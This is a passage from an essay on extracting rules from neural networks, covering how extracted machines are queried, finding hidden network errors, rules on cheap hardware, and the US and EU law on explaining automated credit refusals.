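Trying sequences on the network one after another cannot rule out an output, because a longer sequence might still produce it. With two input symbols there are more than a million sequences of length 20, and even if none of them produces the output, one of length 21 might. A search of a state machine always ends, because any state that can be reached at all can be reached without visiting a state twice, by cutting out the loops. A program therefore has to follow each transition only once. The machine with 39,200 states that Blair and Pollack extracted from one of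 their networks is too large for a person to read, but it has only 78,400 transitions, which an ordinary computer can search in well under a second.

A program can compare two models in much the same way. It runs both machines side by side and tracks which pair of states they are in. Two machines with 11 states each have at most 121 pairs. If the program finds no pair in which the outputs differ, the machines agree on sequences of any length. Otherwise it returns the shortest sequence on which they disagree. Comparing the networks' weights would not show whether they behave the same, because two networks with different weights may behave identically.

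Such comparisons matter most when there are many networks. Jacobsson points out that researchers can generate simulated systems far faster than they can study them, and that few people would spend months on one network out of thousands. In the experiment above, for example, all 100 networks gave the same outputs, but the extracted machines were of two types, 90 of one and 10 of the other. Jacobsson suspects that the networks had found different internal solutions but leaves the explanation open.

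A program can also check if-then rules for contradictions. Two rules with different conclusions contradict each other if some case satisfies both. With yes/no inputs, this happens unless one rule requires "yes" for an input where the other requires "no". Ten thousand rules form about 50 million pairs, which a computer can check quickly. A program can compare extracted rules with a written policy in the same way.

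Some questions are still hard to answer, however. Suppose the bank wants to know what share of the eight kinds of applicant its loan rules approve. The answer is three out of eight. Each of the two approval rules covers two kinds, but applicants with both a job and a home satisfy both rules and must be counted only once. Correcting for overlaps is easy with two rules but can be impractical with thousands. Even deciding whether a list of plain rules covers every possible case is co-NP-complete, as is checking rules against a network. The branches of the four-branch loan tree never overlap, so the bank can add the two kinds of applicant approved by one branch to the one kind approved by another. This makes the tree easier to query than the rules, although it is less comprehensible by the usual count of rules and antecedents.

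The answers can also be wrong if the extraction is inaccurate. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied a variant of CrySSMEx to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicts the next word in simple sentences such as "boys that see girl like woman". After one round of refinement, the extracted machine had five states. In one state, the word "woman" led 4 per cent of the time to a prediction that the sentence would end, whether or not the sentence was complete. Querying this machine would therefore suggest that the network sometimes predicts the end of a sentence too early, although the network never did so on these sentences.

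This mistake is easy to catch, because the machine can supply an example sentence and anyone can check it with one run of the network. The opposite mistake is much harder, because when the machine indicates that something never happens, there is no example to test. That answer is guaranteed to hold for the network only if someone has proved that the machine and the network agree. An imperfect rule set is therefore more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out.

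Proven rules avoid this problem, but they do not cover every input. A controller for Thrun's robot arm could look up each planned position in the ten thousand rules and move only if one of them classifies the position as safe. Any classification it found would match the network's, but it would find none for about one random position in six. The rules would also repeat the network's errors on the positions they cover.

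### Errors in networks with perfect test scores

The most convincing use so far of an extracted model that nobody reads is to find errors that ordinary testing misses. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) combined extraction with L\*, a learning algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns a state machine by querying a teacher about whether a given sequence belongs to the language and whether the machine built so far is correct. If the machine is wrong, the teacher supplies a sequence on which it fails.

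A network can answer the first kind of question by classifying the sequence, but it cannot answer the second, which concerns infinitely many sequences. Weiss and colleagues therefore built a second, rough description of the network by dividing its state space into regions, and compared this description with the machine from L\*. Whenever the two disagreed on a sequence, the program ran the network on it. If the L\* machine was wrong, the program returned the sequence to L\* as a counterexample. If the rough description was wrong, the program divided its regions more finely. The process ended when the two descriptions agreed or time ran out.

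Unlike CrySSMEx, this method chooses its own inputs, so it can test cases that are missing from the data. One network, trained to recognise sequences with balanced parentheses, classified tens of thousands of training sequences without a mistake. During extraction, the program found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted, which a random search had failed to find. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, had perfect scores on its training and test data but accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

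A person can see that "25.net" is not an email address without understanding the extracted machine, which only directs the search. This is close to what Jacobsson had in mind, though it depends on someone being able to recognise a wrong answer. That was easy in these experiments because the researchers had defined the languages themselves. If the search turned up a strange applicant for a network that predicts which borrowers will default, there would be no known correct answer to check the prediction against.

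In 2019, the same three researchers extended the approach to recurrent networks that give a probability for each possible next symbol. The approach is harder to apply to today's language models. Most are transformers, which look back over all the earlier text instead of updating a state of fixed size, so they have no single state space to divide in the same way. L\* also has to try every input symbol in every state it finds. That is manageable with a few dozen characters, but a language model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of words and word fragments. Researchers who study these models have mostly extracted rules for individual components or narrow decisions, as Friedman and Gajcin and their colleagues did. Those rules could also be used to search for errors, but generating test cases from vague labels such as "violent request" is less mechanical than following transitions in a machine.

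### Databases, editing and reuse

Other uses rely on the merit that Craven called flexibility: different programs can use the same rules for different purposes. For example, the two loan rules translate directly into a query in SQL, the standard database language:

`SELECT id FROM applicants WHERE past_default = 'no' AND (steady_job = 'yes' OR owns_home = 'yes')`

The database can then list everyone in its records whom the rules would approve. A network would have to process every record to produce the same list. A database with an index on past defaults can skip applicants who have defaulted, and it can combine the query with others, for instance to list approved applicants who live near a certain branch. Since a program writes the query, this works just as well with thousands of rules.

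Rules are also easier to change. If the bank decides that owning a home should no longer count, a program can find every rule that mentions homes, and in the loan example it would delete one of the two rules. A larger network usually has no comparable part to delete, because the effect of owning a home is spread over many units. But the edited rules no longer describe the network, so the change has no effect unless the bank uses the rules to make its decisions. In Zhou's terms, the bank has then switched from describing a network to using one to obtain a better classifier.

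The bank could also use Towell and Shavlik's KBANN to turn the edited rules back into a network, then train it for a related task, such as approving credit cards. A program can again do the translation, but somebody has to decide which rules apply to the new task. That is simple for two rules, but for two thousand it would require either a test on new data or a lot of reading.

### Rules on cheap hardware

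Small devices offer another reason to replace a network, since rules may need less computation. El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bern2Edge*, convert large networks into forms that run on field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. They first train a compact network to imitate the large one. Its hidden units use adjustable curves (Bernstein polynomials), and the bends in each curve supply the thresholds for the rules. An antecedent requires a weighted sum of the inputs to lie between two limits:

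$$z_{\text{low}} \leq \sum_i w_i x_i + \beta \leq z_{\text{high}}$$

These rules are hard to read. One rule set, which used census data to predict whether a person has a high income, had 29 rules with an average of 1.7 antecedents each, and each antecedent combined up to 7 of the 14 inputs. The rules covered 84 per cent of the test cases, and a small decision tree handled the rest.

The table compares three ways of putting this task on the same chip. Multiplier blocks are the specialised circuits that do most of a network's arithmetic.

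| Version | Accuracy (%) | Clock cycles per prediction | Multiplier blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, 8-bit | 84.6 | 40,305 | 273 |
| Compact network | 84.6 | 70 | 69 |
| Rules with small tree | 83.1 | 151 | 30 |

The rules need 89 per cent fewer multiplier blocks than the large network and lose 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. Most of the improvement in speed, however, comes from the compact network, which is as accurate as the large one and twice as fast as the rules. The case for rules is even weaker on a much smaller chip, where the 29 rules used 16 multiplier blocks and took 156 cycles. A network with four hidden units used 18 blocks, took 61 cycles, consumed less power and was about one percentage point more accurate. El-Din and colleagues acknowledge that rules are the best choice on that chip only when multiplier blocks are the scarcest resource.

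The rules have a clearer advantage when someone wants a guarantee. Sensors are never exact, so an engineer may want proof that small errors in the readings cannot change a decision. If each input $x_i$ can be wrong by at most $\epsilon_i$, the weighted sum in an antecedent can shift by at most

$$\sum_i |w_i|\,\epsilon_i$$

Given a range of possible error for each input, a program can work out exactly which antecedents in a rule set could change. In a network, the ranges have to pass through several layers, and the estimates usually become too wide. El-Din and colleagues compared rules and networks on data from a gamma-ray telescope, allowing errors of up to 5 per cent of each input's standard deviation. They could prove the decision stable for 42.7 per cent of cases with the rules, 16.0 per cent with the compact network and 12.4 per cent with a similar ReLU network.

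The networks may be just as stable in practice, since a failed proof doesn't mean that an error would change the decision. The test also included only cases that the rules covered and classified correctly, which favours the rules. Still, the test supports the idea that a symbolic form makes some questions easier to answer. The guarantee applies to a device that runs the rules but not to the network, which disagreed with the rules on about 2 per cent of these cases even without errors in the inputs.

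El-Din and colleagues also present the gaps in the rule set as a safeguard, because the device can report when no rule applies. They tested this on US income data by extracting rules for California and applying them to other states. Coverage fell from 90.1 to 85.8 per cent, which would alert an operator that something had changed. But accuracy on the covered cases also fell, from 80.3 to 76.4 per cent, and the device would not report those errors.

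The same team put its adjustable curves into a small language model but did not extract rules from it, reasoning that rules about the model's internal numbers would mean little to people. That is a good reason if people are going to read the rules, but it would not matter for rules meant for a chip. It is unknown whether rules could replace the layers with these curves without a large loss of accuracy.

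### A longer list of criteria

The four standard measures do not capture most of these uses. Taha and Ghosh proposed a longer list, which Nguyen and colleagues summarise as eleven criteria.

| Criterion | What it concerns | Requires a reader? |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | How much information an explanation presents | Yes |
| Comprehensiveness | How fully the rules represent the network's knowledge (fidelity) | No |
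| Comprehensibility | How well the rules convey how the model works | Yes |
| Transparency | How easily people can inspect the rules to explain decisions | Yes |
| Generalisation | How well the rules perform on new data | No |
| Mobility | Whether the method works on different kinds of network | No |
| Adaptability | Whether the rules can be updated after further training | No |
| Theory refinement | Whether the method can overcome missing data or faulty expert knowledge | No |
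| Robustness | How little noise in the training data affects the rules | No |
| Computational complexity | The resources needed to extract the rules and to apply them | No |
| Scalability | How the method copes with larger problems and networks | No |

By this count, eight of the eleven criteria make sense for a rule set that nobody reads. Adaptability matters particularly for a proxy, because its answers go out of date whenever someone retrains the network. But the list does not include ease of querying. The closest criterion is computational complexity, which includes the computation needed to apply the rules. But applying the rules answers a question about one case, and a proxy is least needed for questions of that kind.

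Jacobsson does not propose a way to measure how easy a rule set is to query either. The thesis gives sample questions, such as which inputs lead from one state to another without passing through a third, but leaves the query language for later work. A measure would need a fixed set of questions, the time taken to answer each, and the share of answers that are also true of the network. The results would depend heavily on the questions. For example, if the question were what share of cases the rules approve, a long decision tree would do well and a short list of overlapping rules might do badly.

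### Knowing what to ask

The main objection to Jacobsson's argument is that people who do not understand a model may not know what to ask it. Jacobsson concedes that the most significant queries and their answers may be beyond human comprehension, so querying would only postpone the problem.

The difficulty can arise with simple questions too. In the chest X-ray study by Ngan and colleagues, a medical professional looking at the tree noticed the puzzling collarbone features, a possible sign of a shortcut. A program could answer the question "does the network rely on the collarbone?" at once from a tree with a million branches, but nobody had a reason to ask it until they saw the tree. Reading a tree can turn up things that nobody had thought to ask about.

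More general questions can make up for some of this. Someone could ask which features change the answer most often, and a list of the top ten would probably have included the collarbone. Jacobsson suggests queries that return a simplified machine, for example the smallest one that accounts for 90 per cent of the outputs. The questioner can read that first and go back to the full version for details. Such a summary is a short, less faithful rule set, and it leaves out rare cases just as pruning does. But the full rule set still exists, so a person with a specific suspicion can check it against the full rules.

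Jacobsson also argues that a query doesn't have to come from a person. CrySSMEx in effect queries its own machine in every round to find where it is most uncertain. Jacobsson then imagines a system that generates statements about a whole population of networks, such as "in every one of these machines, some state is reachable from all the others by the input a", and tries to refute them by experiment, so that the statements that survive would be discoveries. But Jacobsson doesn't define what would generate the statements, and allows that it could be a human user. A program can produce endless true statements about a network that interest no one.

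The objection is therefore weaker where people have already written down what must not happen. A bank that forbids loans to people with past defaults knows what to look for in two million rules, and an engineer with a limit on sensor error knows what to prove. The objection is much stronger when the purpose is to find out whether a network has learned something that nobody expected.

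## What the law requires when a machine decides

Several laws require a bank to explain why it turned down an applicant, and advocates of rule extraction often cite them. These laws differ in who has to give the explanation, how much it must contain, and whether it concerns a single decision or the whole system that made it.

Suppose the refused applicant has a steady job, no home and a past default. The loan unit from the first section gives 4 − 6 − 2 = −4 and declines the loan.

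### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell applicants the outcome within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, the applicant has a right to a statement of the specific reasons. The lender can send the statement with the refusal or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to request it. Lenders that handled 150 or fewer applications in the previous year may give all this information orally.

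Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, requires the statement to be specific and give the principal reasons (*§ 1002.9 Notifications*). It is not enough for a bank to say that the applicant failed to reach its minimum score.

Under the CFPB's official comments on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, a short statement of reasons can be sufficient. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The comments add that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. For the loan applicant, "past default" would be enough, and the bank would not have to disclose its weights, its threshold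 or how it treats everyone else.

Lenders still have to identify the principal factors. The comments do not prescribe a method, but they describe two acceptable ones for scoring systems. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors with the largest shortfalls. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other the average for all applicants. The table applies both to the loan unit, assuming that all eight kinds of applicant are equally common and that "just above" means a sum of 1 or 2.

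| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Owns home | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Past default | −6 | 0 | −3 |

Both methods rank the past default first and the lack of a home second. But owning a home would only have raised the sum to −1, so the applicant would still have been denied. If more than three quarters of all applicants had a past default and half owned homes, the second method would rank the lack of a home first. An applicant who read that notice might reasonably save up for a house, apply again, and be denied again.

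A rule avoids this mistake. In the tree version of the loan rules, the applicant matches "IF past default THEN decline", which doesn't mention a home. The rule also shows directly that nobody with a past default can pass, which a reader would have to work out from the list of weights. The comments require a lender that refuses someone because of an automatic-denial factor, such as a bankruptcy, to disclose that specific factor. The past default works like one, although the unit just adds it up with the other inputs.

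The two methods also assume that each factor has its own points, which is true of a simple scorecard but not of a network with hidden units. According to regreport.info's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020), the CFPB acknowledged that lenders might be uncertain how to apply its example methods, which dated from 1982, to AI models.

### Guidance on complex algorithms

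In 2022 the CFPB took a firmer position in Circular 2022-03 (Federal Register, 2022), which concerned lenders whose models are too complex for them to accurately identify why they refused credit. The CFPB concluded that these lenders must still give specific reasons and that not understanding their own model is no defence. It also concluded that the law does not permit lenders to use a complex algorithm if this prevents them from giving accurate reasons.

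According to a footnote in the circular, post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and lenders must be able to validate the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". This caution applies to most extracted rule sets, since they are post-hoc approximations.

A fidelity score would not be enough to validate the reasons. Suppose a network refuses people because of their postcode, and most people with past defaults live in the postcodes it penalises. The rule "IF past default THEN decline" might then match the network on 95 per cent of cases and still give this applicant a false reason. The chest X-ray trees had the same problem. The bank can check a single refusal more directly by changing "past default" to "no past default", leaving everything else alone and running the network again. If the result is still a refusal, the default alone does not explain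 it.

A second circular, which the CFPB (2024) released in September 2023 and later published in the Federal Register, addresses whether lenders using AI may rely on the checklist in the agency's sample forms when none of the listed reasons is accurate. The forms, in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, have boxes to tick under the heading "Principal Reason(s)". Under the existing official comments, ticking the closest box does not satisfy the regulation if the lender did not use that factor.

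The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were part of a batch of 67 documents, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. The trade publication National Mortgage Professional reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the agency issued Circular 2026-03, with much the same message, on 5 May 2026. I would not base a compliance programme on this single trade report.

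The 2022 circular was a statement of policy that imposed no legal requirements of its own, so its withdrawal leaves the Act, the regulation and the official comments in force. As Diane Thompson of the National Consumer Law Center put it, "The law is still the law." But lenders no longer have a clear official statement that an opaque model is no excuse. A court could still reach that conclusion from the regulation, which requires accurate reasons and makes no exception for complicated methods.

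### The dispute over a European right to explanation

In the European Union, the main source of such duties is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers far more than credit. The duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides how and why to use someone's personal data. The judgment in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) reprints the relevant provisions:

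- Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to tell people, without waiting for a request, about automated decisions that significantly affect them. It must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences.
- Article 15 gives people a right to the same information on request, along with a copy of their data.
- Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions for contracts, for decisions that legislation authorises and for explicit consent. Under the first and last of these, people can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.
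- Recital 71 mentions a further safeguard, the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals form the preamble to an EU law. They guide its interpretation but do not bind anyone by themselves.

The word "explanation" thus appears in the preamble but not in the articles, and scholars argued for years about what this implies. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman claimed in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation must at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, and that this was possible only if people could put the trained model into words and understand it. On that reading, the law comes close to requiring the kind of comprehensible description that rule extraction tries to produce.

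Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a particular decision. For the loan unit, the first explanation might be "we consider employment, home ownership and past defaults, and a default counts heavily against you", and the second "we refused you because of your default". Articles 13 and 14 apply before there is a decision to explain, so they can only require the first kind. Article 15 uses the same words, and Wachter and colleagues concluded that it required no more. They pointed out that legislators had considered putting a right to explanation in the binding text but left it in the recital.

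On their reading, a bank could also escape Article 22, which covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, by having an employee approve whatever a credit agency's score suggested. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The agency must then provide the information, even though the bank sends the refusal.

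### Why a formula is not enough

The Court settled most of the remaining dispute in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman, identified as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

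An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that lead to the same value. The expert thought the company should also give her a list of the scores it had produced with the same calculation in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, by contrast, held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of its result in their case. The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, however complex they are, so that people can understand which of their data the system used and how. The Court derived this right from the purpose of the other rights, because people cannot effectively contest a decision without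 understanding the reasons for it.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. This part of the ruling matters most for rule extraction, because a bank that sent its applicant the 12,802 rules that Lal and Mithal extracted from their income network would fail the test for the same reason as a bank that sent the network's weights. A simple formula is more likely to be acceptable, since the Court referred to complex ones. The loan unit's sum has only three weights and might be sufficient with a sentence of explanation.

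For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested a much shorter answer. A national court could find it sufficient to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. The bank could write:

> Without the past default, we would have approved your application. Owning a home would not have changed our decision.

The bank can produce both statements by running the unit two more times, which gives sums of 2 and −1. Such statements are called counterfactual explanations. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed them as a way to explain decisions without opening the black box.

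Goodman and Flaxman were therefore correct that a right to explanation exists, though the Court based it on Article 15 and used the recital only as a guide. The judgment does not support their further assumption that people must be able to understand the trained model. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) still describes the right as implicit. The wording does leave it implicit, but this makes little practical difference after the ruling.

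### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold any further information, and Austrian law generally excluded access that would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this blanket exclusion. A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

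A rule set that faithfully describes the whole network is effectively a working copy of the lender's model, so lenders have reason to keep it secret. Competitors could use it, and applicants could learn from it which answers to change. The single rule about defaults reveals much less, which gives lenders another reason to explain only the decision at hand. An authority that wants to check the explanation may need far more material, but it has computers and experts, so the material need not be short enough for CK to read.

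### The AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates an explicit right to explanation. It covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

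Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated, such as a loan officer's decision based on a score and other evidence. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An applicant the loan unit refused automatically would therefore rely mainly on the GDPR.

Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, although Prajescu and Confalonieri give 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind, to December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 depends on the same classification of systems, so anyone who wants to invoke it should first check the timetable in the amended Act.

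### What each form of explanation supplies

The bank could give the refused applicant the full rule set (the four branches of the loan unit's tree), the single rule that covers the case ("IF past default THEN decline"), or a list of reasons ("past default"). The table compares these explanations with the legal duties to explain.

| Duty | Full rule set | Single rule | List of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
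| Specific reasons (Regulation B) | More than the law asks, and the bank must still pick out the principal reasons | Sufficient, if the network really used that factor | Sufficient, on the same condition |
| Meaningful information about the logic (GDPR, Article 15) | Possibly sufficient with four rules, but not with thousands | Probably sufficient with a note on which data the bank used | Probably insufficient, since it leaves out how the data led to the result |
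| Role of the system and main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | Leaves out the system's role | Gives a main element but not the role | Gives a main element but not the role |

The American and European duties differ most in the last column. Under Regulation B, the bank doesn't have to say how a factor counted, but the Court of Justice wants the applicant to understand the procedure. In Europe, the bank must also supplement the single rule, which mentions only the default. The applicant is entitled to know that the bank also processed data about their job and home.

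Some extraction methods produce only the rules that one person needs. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe LORE, a pedagogical method based on a model's outputs for cases similar to the one being explained. It returns a rule for the decision and counterfactual rules that show which changes would reverse it. For the loan applicant, a counterfactual rule could be "IF steady job AND no past default THEN approve". This output fits the Court's suggestion well, and it stays short even if a faithful description of the whole network would take thousands of rules. But it is an approximation, so the bank would have to check it against the network before sending it.

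Prajescu and Confalonieri prefer explanations in the form of arguments and counterarguments, because legal rules have exceptions and people dispute how they apply. Such explanations may suit a judge's decision better than a loan refusal, in which the bank's model applies no legal rule.

### Contesting a decision

An explanation alone does not give the applicant a way to change the outcome. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the applicant can demand human review and contest the refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no equivalent. An American applicant can learn that the reason was a past default, but the Act does not require the bank to reconsider.

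American law lets people challenge the data. United Way's *Adverse Action Notice* explains that if the lender used a credit report, the notice must tell applicants that they can dispute the report's accuracy and get a free copy within 60 days. It must also state that the agency that supplied the report did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires this, but the lender must still give its specific reasons. Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027, when banks there will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*).

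Suppose the default belongs to someone else with the same name. The list of reasons is enough to alert the applicant, who can then have the record corrected. From the counterfactual, the applicant also learns that the correction will be enough to get the loan. If the default is genuine and the applicant thinks it unfair to refuse everyone who has ever had one, the applicant can see from the single rule what to object to. But only the European applicant has a right to put that objection to a person at the bank.

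### Keeping records

Record-keeping laws serve people who investigate a decision later. Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer applications for 25 months, along with the information they used and the reasons they gave. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically while they run. A rule set cannot replace these records, because it contains neither the applicant's data nor the decision. It may also mislead an investigator if the lender has retrained the network since it refused the application and extracted the rules from the new version.

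### Avoiding discrimination

Whatever reasons lenders give for their decisions, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits them from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. Congress expected that having to give reasons would make lenders more reluctant to discriminate. But a lender can give a truthful reason for a decision made by a discriminatory system. Prajescu and Confalonieri cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a risk model was twice as likely to flag people as possible fraudsters if they had dual nationality. Even if a family had learned why the model flagged them, they could not have seen that pattern from their own case.

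A full rule set can reveal a forbidden condition, such as "IF not married", that would not appear in the explanations of most individual decisions. Proxies are harder to spot. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. "Steady job" looks like a sensible condition in the loan rules, but whether it excludes one group much more often than another depends on who has steady jobs, which the rules don't show. An investigator could compare the approval rates of different groups without seeing any rules.

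Federal regulators no longer treat such a difference as a violation of the Act by itself. For decades, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which an unjustified practice could be unlawful because of its effects, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. A rule of April 2026 removed this test, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, and took effect on 21 July 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Housing and consumer groups have sued, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the parties will file briefs until January 2027. For now, evidence of intent matters more under this Act, and a rule set extracted from a network is weak evidence of what anyone at the bank intended.

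The GDPR has a narrower rule in Article 22, which generally forbids automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, unless the person has explicitly consented or a substantial public interest justifies them. A bank can keep such data out of a network's inputs without extracting rules from the network, but this does not remove proxies for the data.

### Whether the law requires a readable model

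None of these laws requires rule extraction or a model that people can understand as a whole. The duties to explain cover what the applicant must be told, and the lender may choose how to produce the explanation. It may therefore keep a neural network if it can show by other means why the network refused someone. The withdrawn 2022 circular came closest to banning opaque models, but it barred them only when the lender could not give specific and accurate reasons.

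The AI Act also has requirements for whole systems. Providers of high-risk systems must give the organisations that use them instructions for interpreting the output, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Prajescu and Confalonieri take this to favour transparency by design over post-hoc explanation. However, the Act's article on human oversight refers to the interpretation tools and methods available, which is compatible with both. A rule set could be one of those tools, but the Act does not name any specific technique.

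The Court of Justice requires an account that is concise and describes what the system actually did. This requirement resembles Craven's definition of extraction, but Craven wanted to describe the whole network, while an applicant needs an account of only one decision. That usually makes the legal task much easier. It also weakens the legal argument for extracting a complete rule set, since a bank can often explain a refusal accurately by changing a few of the applicant's answers and running the network again.

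## Whether extracted rules can hold a decision system to account

For a bank to be accountable, outsiders must be able to check whether its stated reasons are true and whether it applies them to everyone alike, so an accurate explanation of one refusal is not enough. A rule set for the whole network looks well suited to this, because it commits the bank to one account of all its decisions.

### Extraction in credit scoring

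Researchers promoted rule extraction for credit scoring partly on legal grounds. In *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation*, Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003) extracted rules from networks trained on three real credit data sets. They displayed the rules as decision tables so that a credit manager could look up why the network classed an applicant as a good or bad risk.

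*Comprehensible credit scoring models using rule extraction from support vector machines* (2007) applies rule extraction to support vector machines, whose decisions depend on a complex mathematical function. It tests Trepan among other methods. The paper calls comprehensibility in medical diagnosis and credit scoring "a key requirement and even a regulatory recommendation". It reports that the extracted rules lost only a small percentage in performance compared with the original models.

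A small loss of accuracy supports replacing a bank's model with the extracted rules much more strongly than it supports keeping the model and using the rules to explain it. If the model is right about 80 per cent of applicants and the rules about 79 per cent, the rules' fidelity, meaning the share of applicants on whom they agree with the model, could be anywhere from 59 to 99 per cent.

### What legal experts found missing

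In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to judge explanations of a loan refusal against the GDPR. They contacted about thirty people, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. Participants acted as a bank's internal consultant, reviewing what the bank proposed to send to a customer.

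The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. State and colleagues trained it on 1,000 German credit records from the 1970s, lightly modernised (owning a telephone became owning an electric car). It classified 81.5 per cent of test cases correctly. Since 70 per cent of the customers in the data were good risks, approving everybody would have been correct about 70 per cent of the time.

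Every participant saw a chart, produced by a method called SHAP, of how much each feature mattered to the model overall. Each also saw two of three explanations for the individual customer: a SHAP chart for that decision, a table of counterfactuals from a program called DiCE, and a pair of rules from LORE. They assessed these for two customers the model had classed as high risk, one correctly and one wrongly.

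The LORE rule for a refusal had five conditions, concerning the customer's checking account, loan amount, instalments, assets and savings. The savings condition, for example, was "savings_account <= 0.33". Under the second rule, the customer would count as a good risk if the checking account value were above 0.50 and everything else stayed the same. These values are evidently rescaled, since the rule requires an amount of at most 0.06 and the table for the same case gives the loan as 1,282 euros. A customer who worked this out would find that one condition for the refusal was asking for a small loan, but could not tell from the rules whether asking for more would help.

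Only four participants saw the LORE rules. One found them "hardly helpful" and another "fairly intelligible". They agreed that the presentation was unclear, particularly about what would happen if the customer's circumstances changed in some way other than the one suggested. Overall, they judged the rules insufficient to explain the decision. Two disagreed that the rules would let a customer contest the decision effectively, and the other two were undecided.

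The DiCE table did slightly better on this point. A small majority of the judgments were that it would help a customer contest the refusal, though not that it would help anyone verify that the refusal was lawful and fair. Its suggestions were odd for a customer who had no checking account and at most two dependants. The first was to have an overdrawn account and at least three dependants, and the second was to have an overdrawn account and a guarantor. Both are correct statements about the forest, but only the second resembles advice, while the first is more useful as grounds for a complaint about the model.

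A better rule would not supply most of what the experts found missing. They wanted plain text alongside the charts and rules, details of the data behind the model, and the weight of each feature in the customer's own case. In the interviews, some also wanted to know why the bank was entitled to count a factor, as well as how it had counted it. One said that such explanations mostly lacked the arguments a person would want to make against a refusal. Rule extraction cannot supply a justification, because a network contains no argument for its own weights.

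The study had few participants, most of them academics from the researchers' own professional network, so it is better at identifying complaints than at measuring how common they are. It also tested explanations of single decisions, not a rule set for a whole model. State and colleagues told participants to assume that the explanations were truthful, which is the assumption critics of post-hoc explanation are least willing to accept.

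### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, the best-known of these critics, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that an explanation that is sometimes wrong cannot be relied on at all, because nobody knows in advance when it is wrong. In her example, an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time. A tenth of the explanations are then incorrect, and doubt about them extends to the model they are supposed to make trustworthy.

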